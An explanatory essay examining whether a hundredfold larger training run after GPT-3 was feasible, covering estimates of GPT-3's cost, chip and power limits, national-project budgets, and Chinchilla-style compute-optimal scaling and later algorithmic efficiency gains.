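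Power has since become a problem because it is hard to deliver enough of it to one place. The 33,000 A100s in the table would have drawn about 13 megawatts at 400 watts each. The American supercomputer Summit already had a capacity of 13 megawatts in 2019, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, so a hundredfold run would not have strained the grid. By mid-2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was using 280 megawatts for its Colossus cluster in Tennessee. The local grid could not supply that much, so xAI brought in mobile generators. When Meta trained Llama 3, tens of thousands of chips would stop or start at the same moment, for example to save a copy of the model, and the data centre's demand would suddenly rise or fall by tens of megawatts.

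### What money could buy, and how quickly

A rich company can hire engineers, order chips and build power stations, which is the obvious objection to this view. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI, has measured how fast companies did this once they were willing to spend. In June 2026 it found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus held the record. At 2024 speeds, Prometheus could in principle have done a hundredfold training run in little more than a day.

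This growth was very fast, but much slower than Jones had feared. At one doubling every seven months, a hundredfold increase takes almost four years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems, so the same increase would take five years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives about the same pace for chip production, with the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

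These rates reflect what companies wanted as well as what they could get, so they do not prove that supply was the limit. But Epoch also estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which suggests that buyers would have taken more. The leading developers also could not have gained very much by taking over everyone else's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so they could have increased their combined share at most fivefold.

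A single determined buyer can sometimes move faster. In Epoch's data, xAI's Colossus grew from the equivalent of 25,000 H100s to 100,000 within a few weeks in the summer of 2024, and reached 200,000 the following February. That is close to the "months" Jones predicted, but xAI was buying a chip already in mass production and could use methods that other companies had spent four years developing. Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies could build gigawatt data centres in two years or less.

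These rates allow a rough guess at how soon after GPT-3 an eager company could have done a training run a hundred times larger. In April 2021 the trillion-parameter test used about an eleventh of the computing speed needed to finish such a run in 90 days. At one doubling every seven to nine months, closing that gap would take 24 to 31 months, until some time in 2023. A crash programme started in 2020 might have saved a year, because a company could have bought a larger machine than the one in that test. It could hardly have finished within months, because the necessary A100s were only beginning to leave the factory and the software to coordinate them was not yet public.

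Limits on engineering and chip supply were enough to make Jones's timing wrong, whether or not developers also lacked conviction. The spending overhang depends on what a developer could do soon, so a fair value for 2020 and 2021 is perhaps 10. A value of 100 counts only the money. But each barrier gave way within about four years, so these limits don't disprove the broader claim that the largest run could grow a hundredfold without a new scientific idea. The delay mattered mainly because developers had to go through intermediate sizes first, which let them and their competitors see what a model from a run ten times larger could do.

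## What GPT-3 cost and how that compared with company and state budgets

Most people who argued about a spending overhang assumed GPT-3 cost about $5 million, a figure OpenAI did not publish. Other estimates range from under $100,000 to $49 million, mainly because people were pricing different things, from the chips alone to a whole research project. Whether a training run a hundred times larger looks trivial or very expensive depends on which estimate is used.

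### The price of one run

The $5 million is close to the estimate by Li, who took the 355 years that one V100 would need at 28 trillion operations a second and multiplied them by a rent of $1.50 an hour:

355 × 365 × 24 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.66 million,

which Li gave as $4.6 million. A customer would pay this for renting the chips, training GPT-3 once and making no mistakes. The rent covers electricity and the provider's profit, but the estimate leaves out experiments and salaries.

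The assumed speed looks like the weakest part of Li's estimate. A V100 has circuits for multiplying matrices, called tensor cores, that give it a theoretical speed of 112 trillion operations a second. Li did not count on them because real models gained far less from them than that figure would imply. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training, instead assumed that each chip ran at a full 130 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take only 77 chip-years and cost about $1 million at the rental price Li used.

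GPT-3's electricity use gives a way to choose between the two. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put it at 1,287 megawatt-hours, with an average of about 325 watts per V100 that OpenAI had measured. If cooling and power distribution added 10%, the number of chip-hours was

1,287,000 kWh ÷ (0.325 kW × 1.1) ≈ 3.6 million,

or 411 chip-years. Each chip therefore did about 24 trillion useful operations a second, less than a fifth of its theoretical maximum. Li's guess was slightly optimistic, and *Carbontracker*'s assumption was more than five times too fast. With the corrected time, Li's method gives $5.4 million, so the popular figure is a good estimate of what it set out to measure. The electricity itself would have cost about $129,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a third of what hippke had assumed.

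In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones priced computing by the petaflop/s-day. A V100 running at 30 trillion operations a second does about 11 petaflop/s-days of work in a year. If it costs $10,000 and is written off over that year, each petaflop/s-day costs a little over $900, which Jones rounded to $1,000. At that rate, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days cost $3.6 million.

Jones thought the true cost of computing could be far lower, because Nvidia charged cloud companies much more than it charged gamers. The RTX 2080 Ti gaming card cost $1,000 and had a theoretical speed of 125 trillion operations a second. The same arithmetic gives about $22 per petaflop/s-day, which Jones rounded to $25, putting the cost of GPT-3 at $91,000.

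Jones's $25 figure is less than the run's electricity bill. It assumes that the cards work at full speed and that their owner needs no servers or network to connect them. Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching such efficiency, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. He still thought $25 was a useful lower bound, but the measured speed of GPT-3's chips suggests that it was too low to help much with budgeting.

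### Experiments, failures and salaries

Developers rarely train only the model they publish. A month before GPT-3 appeared, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020), from AI21 Labs, a startup that later built a model of GPT-3's size, warned that people often overlooked the additional training runs. It estimated that one run of the largest version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, cost well above $1.3 million at list prices. Google had probably trained that version two or three times and smaller ones hundreds of times, so the whole project may have cost $10 million. If the ratio of project cost to the cost of one run was the same for GPT-3, Li's estimate of $4.6 million for one run would imply about $35 million for the project.

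OpenAI trained the full GPT-3 only once, so its ratio of total compute to final-run compute was probably lower. The seven smaller versions added about 14% to the compute of the main run, and failed attempts and other experiments must have added more. Meta's engineers estimated that their GPT-3 copy cost roughly twice as much in total as its final run. BLOOM's developers spent about 63% of their compute on smaller models, so their total was 2.7 times the final run.

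OpenAI may also have paid more than the rental price Li found. A central estimate for the final run is $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million). For all the project's compute, including experiments, the estimate is $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). Spread over 3.6 million chip-hours, $12 million is about $3.30 an hour, more than twice Li's price. The top of the interval would mean over $9 an hour, which is hard to believe for a company whose main partner was supplying the machines. The $49 million estimate also implies that the whole project used about four times as much compute as the final run, but OpenAI's earlier scaling research should have made so much experimentation unnecessary.

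Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, arrived at only $4 million for the hardware used in GPT-3's whole development, experiments included. They treated the developer as an owner of chips and charged the project only for the value that the chips lost while it was using them. Their inputs allow a rough reconstruction:

1. A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018, or about $23,800 with its share of the server and network.
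2. Newer chips reduce an old chip's value by about 28% a year, so by early 2020 that equipment was worth perhaps $13,800.
3. At the corresponding rate of loss, a year's use of it cost about $4,400, and the 411 chip-years of the final run cost $1.8 million.
4. Their median estimate for a project's total compute is 2.2 times the final run, which brings the cost to $4 million.

Training a model should cost less on owned hardware than on rented hardware, and across many models Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as their estimates of owners' costs. Their method can also underestimate costs. For Meta's copy of GPT-3, it gave $700,000, while the training logbook recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour, or almost $2 million in total. They considered such estimates generally accurate to within a factor of three or four.

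They also estimated staff costs, which most other estimates had left out. Across GPT-3 and three later models, researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, and hardware for 47% to 64%. Those ranges imply that GPT-3 cost between $6 million and $9 million to develop, including $2 million to $4 million for staff.

Jones had guessed $10 million for labour. Cottier and colleagues assumed pay of about $330,000 a year, including shares in the company, so $10 million would have employed 30 people full-time for a year. They counted only 25 contributors to GPT-3 and assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on it. Jones's figure is high but not absurd, because both that fraction and the value of shares in such a young company are guesses.

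The table compares the estimates. The rent in the $12 million and $49 million rows is the one implied by GPT-3's electricity use.

| Estimate for GPT-3 | Amount | How it prices the chips | Experiments and failed runs | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, lower bound | $0.09 million | Gaming cards, written off in a year, at full theoretical speed | No | No |
| Jones, V100 price | $3.6 million | V100s, written off in a year, at a quarter of theoretical speed | No | No |
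| Li | $4.6 million | V100s rented at $1.50 an hour, at a similar speed | No | No |
| Final run at a higher rent | $12 million | V100s rented at about $3.30 an hour | No | No |
| All compute at a higher rent | $49 million | The same | Yes | No |
| Cottier and colleagues, hardware | $4 million | Value lost by chips the developer owns | Yes | No |
| Cottier and colleagues, hardware, energy and staff | $6–9 million | The same | Yes | Yes |

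### A hundred and a thousand times larger

The simplest way to price a larger run is to multiply each estimate by 100 or 1,000.

| Basis | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, lower bound | $9 million | $91 million |
| Jones, V100 price | $364 million | $3.6 billion |
| Li | $460 million | $4.6 billion |
| Final run at a higher rent | $1.2 billion ($0.5–3.3 billion) | $12 billion ($5–33 billion) |
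| All compute at a higher rent | $4.9 billion ($1.5–13 billion) | $49 billion ($15–130 billion) |
| Cottier and colleagues, hardware | $400 million | $4 billion |
| Cottier and colleagues, hardware, energy and staff | $0.6–0.9 billion | $6–9 billion |

Jones's estimate of $1 billion for a training run 100 times the size of GPT-3's holds up well. It is more than twice what his own V100 price implies, and it would have covered the run under every calculation except the two that assume a higher rental price. The $4.9 billion estimate is probably too high because it also multiplies spending on experiments by 100, and developers who trust a scaling law can do most of their experiments on small models.

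But Jones also put the price of a thousandfold model at $1 billion, which doesn't fit his other figures. He assumed it would need 1 million petaflop/s-days, but a thousand times GPT-3's compute is 3.64 million, which would cost $3.6 billion at $1,000 each. For the model to cost $1 billion, the price would have to be about $275 per petaflop/s-day, and only the gaming-card estimate in the table is that low.

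All these estimates assume that a developer can rent chips by the hour or share them with other projects. In 2020 nobody was renting out a machine large enough for a hundredfold run, so a company would have had to buy one. At the speed GPT-3's chips actually reached, finishing in 90 days would have taken about 167,000 V100s, rather than the 137,000 implied by Nvidia's faster Megatron-LM test. At $23,800 each, the 167,000 chips would have cost about $4 billion. The same run would have needed only 33,000 A100s, which sold for about $15,000 each in 2020, or some $30,600 with server and network. With server and network included, they would have cost $1 billion, which happens to match Jones's figure.

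The company would still own the machine after training. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, 90 days of training would use up less than 8% of its value, or about $80 million. If the model disappointed, a cloud company could rent the chips to customers or use them in its own products. It would therefore have risked much less than $1 billion, provided it could find other work for so many chips. This supports Jones's argument, especially for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which already had customers for computing, but a startup would have risked the full $1 billion.

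### Which company budget?

Jones compared the $1 billion with the spending of those three companies. He put each company's annual spending at about $20 billion on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. The total for all three is $120 billion, which he called "very roughly" $100 billion, so $1 billion is 1% or less of their combined annual spending in these categories.

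However, each company could spend only its own budget. A single company's research and capital spending totals $40 billion, and the run takes 2.5% of it. Much of that $40 billion was also already committed. A large part of a technology company's research spending pays engineers to maintain and improve existing products, and its capital spending goes on buildings and on servers for existing customers. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses.

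Which budget to compare the cost with depends on the question. Jones wanted to know whether a large company could pay for the run without serious financial trouble, so the company's total budget is the right comparison. Even the $4 billion of V100s would have been about a fifth of one company's yearly capital spending, a heavy expense but a possible one. For predicting whether the company will pay, what its managers have approved for similar work is more useful.

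Google approved T5 the year before GPT-3. If Sharir and colleagues are right, it gave the project a budget of about $10 million at list prices, which Google itself would not have had to pay. That budget would easily have covered another GPT-3. A billion-dollar run would have needed a hundred times as much, and no research manager at Google seems to have had that much to allocate. This fits Luan's account of researchers having to collect computing credits from one another.

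Jones's counterexample was Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he thought was much further from market than GPT-3. Investors were clearly willing to put billions into unproven AI. But a funding round pays for a whole company, usually for more than a year, and brings in outsiders to share the risk. Waymo's investors could also estimate what a driverless taxi service might earn, while in 2020 nobody could estimate what a language model might earn if its loss were a fifth lower.

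The Waymo rounds are the best evidence that a project the size of Jones's was financially normal. They are weaker evidence that it could have started immediately, because someone would first have had to turn a research programme into a business investors could value.

### Manhattan Projects and moon landings

Gwern preferred to compare AI spending with what states spend. *The Scaling Hypothesis* mocks researchers who worried about projects costing more than "0.1 milli-Manhattan-Projects". A milli-Manhattan-Project is a thousandth of the cost of developing the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1946 dollars, which Gwern converts to roughly $28 billion today. Scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold might cost up to 10 milli-Manhattan-Projects.

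The joke is slightly too generous by Gwern's own numbers. With the same adjustment for inflation, a $5 million GPT-3 comes to about 0.2 milli-Manhattan-Projects, and a hundredfold run comes to about 22 milli-Manhattan-Projects, or 2% of the Manhattan Project's cost. If the hundredfold run cost $4.9 billion, it would be more than a fifth of the project's cost and would no longer look small by comparison.

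The essay also lists large scientific instruments. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost more than $9 billion, and the United States spent $2 billion on another accelerator it never finished. These figures show that governments will spend billions on research with no obvious commercial use. But physicists can use an accelerator for decades, while a language model may be out of date within two years. Several governments also shared the cost of the Geneva machine and took many years to build it, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a state could pay for a training run.

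Adjusting for inflation also understates how much effort the Manhattan Project took, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, used shares of GDP instead. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to $122 billion in 2025. NASA's spending reached about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion. The $1 trillion that Jones gave for Apollo is therefore about four years of spending at the peak rate and is not comparable to a company's annual budget.

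In 2020 American GDP was about $21 trillion, so the same shares were worth roughly $84 billion and $168 billion a year. Either sum would have covered a thousandfold run on every central estimate in the table, including the $49 billion one. But a government could not have spent the money that way, because most of the chips needed did not exist. Nvidia's sales to data centres were only a few billion dollars a year. A state could have paid Nvidia and its suppliers to build more factories, but that takes years.

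The Manhattan Project was also a wartime effort, and American officials feared that Germany would build the bomb first. No government had a similar fear about language models in 2020. Gwern conceded this, asking how anyone could talk seriously of a military Manhattan Project when the US military did not even let its developers use the standard software for training neural networks. Governments were also busy with the coronavirus. The comparison with state budgets gives a ceiling on what a rich country could pay if it treated AI as an emergency, but it is almost no help in estimating what anyone was likely to pay in the months after GPT-3.

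### What a national project could buy by 2025

The idea had become less far-fetched by November 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, worked out how large a training run such a project could do by the end of 2027, though they did not predict or recommend one.

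They assumed that the government would spend at the Apollo-era rate, $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. An H100 gave about 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. The whole stock of chips would then train one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, using number formats that double the speed. The sum is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

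A second method started from Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over nearly all the AI chips in the United States. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The final estimate was 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 640,000 times the compute of GPT-3 and 500 times that of the largest known training run in mid-2025.

The machine would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought a determined government could supply this. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to put the project first in the queue. Berg and Ho estimated the power plants would cost about $8 billion, a small fraction of what the chips would cost.

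They were less sure about other obstacles. A crisis over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips, most of which come from there. A buyer that large would push up prices. Developers would also need time for trial runs at intermediate sizes, which would have slowed a hundredfold run in 2020 too.

The factor of 500 overstates the spending overhang a state could have opened in 2025, because most of it comes from waiting until the end of 2027. The compute of the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and two and a half more years of that growth would have raised the record 32-fold without a national project. The project itself would account for the remaining factor of about 16, which agrees with Berg and Ho's conclusion that it would put scaling about two years ahead of schedule.

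Part of the factor of 16 comes from pooling existing chips rather than from extra money. Berg and Ho estimated that the largest project could use four to five times as much compute if the government combined the chips that competing companies already had. The Apollo-sized budget was also close to what they expected American companies to spend on AI hardware anyway, about $230 billion a year on average. In 2020 a state could have outspent the whole AI industry many times over, if there had been enough chips to buy, but by 2025 its main advantage was its power to make companies share chips.

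## Whether existing compute already held stronger models

All of these budgets assume that a better model needs a larger training run, but a developer can also try to get a better model from the same compute. OpenAI had divided GPT-3's compute between model size and training text according to advice that turned out to be poor, so it could have trained a better model without any more money or chips. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), gives a formula for estimating how much better.

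### Choosing size and text together

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, to find which combination of parameters and training tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They estimated the answer in three ways.

For the first estimate, they trained models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. A model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has been trained on much text, so the best size is somewhere in between. In both estimates, the best numbers of parameters and tokens each grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should therefore each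 be about three times larger. The 2020 advice was to make the model five times larger and only double the text.

The third estimate came from fitting a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The next term is a penalty for having a limited number of parameters, N, and the last is a penalty for having a limited number of training tokens, D.

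To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) from the 6ND rule and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At this point a 1% larger model would lower the loss by just as much as 1% more text, so moving compute from one to the other gains nothing. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both powers are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A if both exponents are about 0.35.

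Twenty tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. It matches the first method's projections of 1.5 trillion tokens for 67 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens for a trillion parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens, which would have taken 12 to 14 times the compute OpenAI used.

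One reason Hoffmann and colleagues gave for why Kaplan and colleagues had reached such different advice was the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest point roughly when the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated losses measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

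The other reason was the size of the models tested. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Most of the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind had more than 500 million, and they saw a slight bend in the trend that smaller models would not have shown. They also compared the two recommendations by training one model of each recommended size, each with 10^21 FLOP. The model of the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended was clearly better.

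### Chinchilla and Gopher

In the larger test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. In the table, MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, BIG-bench is a set of varied reasoning tasks, and RACE-h tests reading comprehension with questions from school exams.

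| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the 6ND rule (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla used about 17% more training compute than Gopher by the 6ND rule, but Hoffmann and colleagues count the two runs as equal. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also beat GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU with two and a half times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

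These improvements came with a very small fall in loss. The fitted formula gives 1.99 nats for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is under 3% lower. On WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the measured loss fell by about 4%. A few hundredths of a nat can therefore matter a good deal, so the gains for GPT-3 may be more important than their small size suggests.

The two models differed in more than how they divided compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, the mix of text and the tokenizer, and they found that the new algorithm helped. Chinchilla was also more likely to have seen some of the test material, because it trained on four times as much text, so they gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought this was less of a problem. They also had only two comparable runs at this size. But the change in allocation was by far the largest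 difference between the models, and the smaller runs had supported the same conclusion.

### GPT-3's compute, spent differently

The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(175 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 × 10^9)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00 nats.

DeepMind's figure isn't comparable with the 1.73 nats from OpenAI's trend line, because DeepMind used different text and tokens. Limited training text adds four times as much to GPT-3's loss as limited model size does, so OpenAI had made the model much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

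A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens also comes out at 2.00 nats, and it takes

6 × (15 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 34% of GPT-3's compute. That puts GPT-3's algorithmic overhang at just under three. Alternatively, OpenAI could have kept the budget and taken a better model. With about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, close to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss is 1.96 nats, an improvement of 0.040.

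The problem with the threefold figure is that the formula behind it is inconsistent with the other two methods and with the way Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. By this formula, the 15-billion-parameter model matches GPT-3 with the least compute, but it has 80 tokens per parameter, four times the recommended ratio. For GPT-3's full budget, the same constants give an optimum of only 25 billion parameters and more than 2 trillion tokens.

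Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, looked into this for Epoch AI. They recovered many of the original data points from the published charts, fitted the formula again, and found that the 2022 constants matched the data poorly. The reported margins of error were also implausibly narrow. To justify them, DeepMind would have needed hundreds of thousands of training runs, and it had about 400. The new fit is

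L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Its exponents are nearly equal, as the other two methods implied, and its best ratio at these budgets is close to 20 training tokens per parameter. The next table applies both sets of constants to GPT-3 and some alternatives.

| Parameters | Tokens | Share of GPT-3's compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 100% | 2.002 | 2.009 |
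| 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 34% | 2.001 | 2.036 |
| 41 billion | 780 billion | 61% | 1.982 | 2.009 |
| 51 billion | 1 trillion | 97% | 1.962 | 1.993 |

With the 2024 constants, the 15-billion-parameter model no longer matches GPT-3. The model that matches it with the least compute has about 41 billion parameters and needs 61% of GPT-3's compute, so the overhang falls from a factor of nearly three to 1.6. The gain from keeping the full compute budget falls from 0.040 nats to 0.015. Both estimates fall this much because the new formula puts the penalty for GPT-3's limited text at 0.13 nats instead of 0.25, which leaves less to gain from adding text.

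The refit is probably more accurate, since it fits the data better and agrees with the other methods. Either way, GPT-3 had a small overhang, worth between $2 million and $3 million of a $5 million run, while Jones thought companies could spend a hundred times more.

The 2020 advice would have wasted far more compute in the hundredfold run that Jones had in mind, because it called for some 5 trillion parameters and only about a trillion tokens. Under the 2024 constants, a better split would have reached the same loss with a fifth of the compute, and under the 2022 constants with a fifteenth. These figures are rough because they extrapolate the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. Still, a company that followed the best advice available in 2020 and spent $1 billion on a model could probably have trained an equally good one for $200 million or less. That supports the people who thought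 2020 was a bad time to scale up, though none of them seem to have predicted this mistake.

### Smaller models and more copies

The better allocation also reduced the compute needed to use a model. Generating text takes compute in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 41-billion-parameter match for GPT-3 would need less than a quarter as much as GPT-3, and the 15-billion-parameter match less than a tenth. At four bytes per parameter, the 15-billion-parameter model would also fit on a single 80-gigabyte A100, while GPT-3 needs nine.

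The model's smaller size matters more than the saving in training for the older kind of overhang, the number of copies that existing hardware can run. The cluster that could run about 35,000 copies of GPT-3 could run nearly 150,000 copies of the 41-billion-parameter model, which is just as good according to the 2024 formula.

Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a company that expects heavy use of a model can save money overall by training a smaller one for longer than is optimal for training alone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that leading models may now be trained on up to a hundred times as much text as the compute-optimal rule would suggest. But the developer has to find that text, and even the modest alternatives in the table need about three to four times as much as GPT-3 was trained on.

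### Was there more where that came from?

A gain of threefold or less matters to the overhang argument mainly because researchers kept finding others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, so that models could be compared even if they never took the same test. The paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

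At that rate, developers would match the gain from the 2022 result in about seven months if that gain is calculated with the original constants, and in little more than three months with the refitted ones. A hundredfold gain would take two years and seven months. In hindsight, better methods could soon contribute more than all the extra spending Jones had imagined.

A developer in 2020 could not necessarily have had those gains. Patel and Han ran an experiment that comes closer to testing this. They took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses could not be compared across different text.

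Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two effects were largely independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, or a little less than twice as efficient each year. At Ho and colleagues' rate, training would become almost 50,000 times more efficient in six years.

Some of this gap has simple causes. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only at published methods. Ho and colleagues compared finished models, including those from companies that keep their methods secret. Their rate may also not apply to the whole period. Another part comes from methods that improve large models a lot but small ones only a little.

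Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, which passes each token through only some of the model's parameters, might save 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make a run at 10^25 FLOP four times more efficient. If researchers invent the method while runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, part of the measured gain comes from the growth.

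He also shows how to separate the two. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the 2026 model. The gain appears to be a little over threefold. To measure the gain at the old scale, the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at the old scale was 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the difference is small for a company that measures its progress every few months. It could be very large over the six years since GPT-3, because the largest runs have grown enormously.

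### What someone could have used in 2020

An improvement was available but unused in 2020 only if it would have helped at the scale of training feasible then and researchers could have found it with the computers they had. The compute-optimal split between model size and training data meets both conditions. It would have improved GPT-3. In the second of DeepMind's three methods for finding it, no run used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of GPT-3's compute. Hundreds of such runs add up to a lot of compute, but OpenAI could have done many of them, and it had already done a similar but flawed study.

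Much of the improvement from better data was probably also achievable with the compute available in 2020. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain at a tiny scale, largely from taking text from more of the web and filtering it better, for example with a small model trained to recognise useful pages. They caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. A developer in 2020 should therefore not have expected the same gain on a model of GPT-3's size.

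Changes to the models themselves are harder to classify. Patel and Han think these changes often helped mainly by making more compute usable, since larger runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Such methods create an overhang only as developers scale up. A fix for a problem that first appears at a trillion parameters would not have helped someone training GPT-3, and nobody could have tested it without a run large enough to have the problem.

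Reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers, raises this question most clearly. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more capable than its earlier GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests were 127, 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

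This is good evidence that a model about as good at predicting text as GPT-4o could already have become much stronger. It is less clear that GPT-3 could have. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model sometimes gives, and GPT-3 never managed some quite simple tasks, such as spelling a word backwards. Reinforcement learning also takes additional compute, unlike a better split of the existing compute between model size and training text.

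### Better methods or more compute

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and was Anthropic's chief science officer by late 2026, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time. Sam McCandlish, his co-author in 2020, confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

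A budget of 10^26 FLOP is still about 320 times what GPT-3 took. Kaplan's figure is an upper limit, and he wrote that many of the models used considerably less, but it allows runs much larger than the hundredfold one Jones proposed. It also covers only "most" of the models. Another reader, replying to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. So the disclosure doesn't show that anyone could have built a model like these with GPT-3's compute, even with every later improvement.

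Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. As 凤凰网 explains, companies need it for experiments, for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training text, and the experiments don't count towards the final run's compute. A method that cuts the final run's compute tenfold may have taken hundreds of other runs to find. Crediting all the improvement to better methods, as if they had always been available, leaves out the compute used to discover them.

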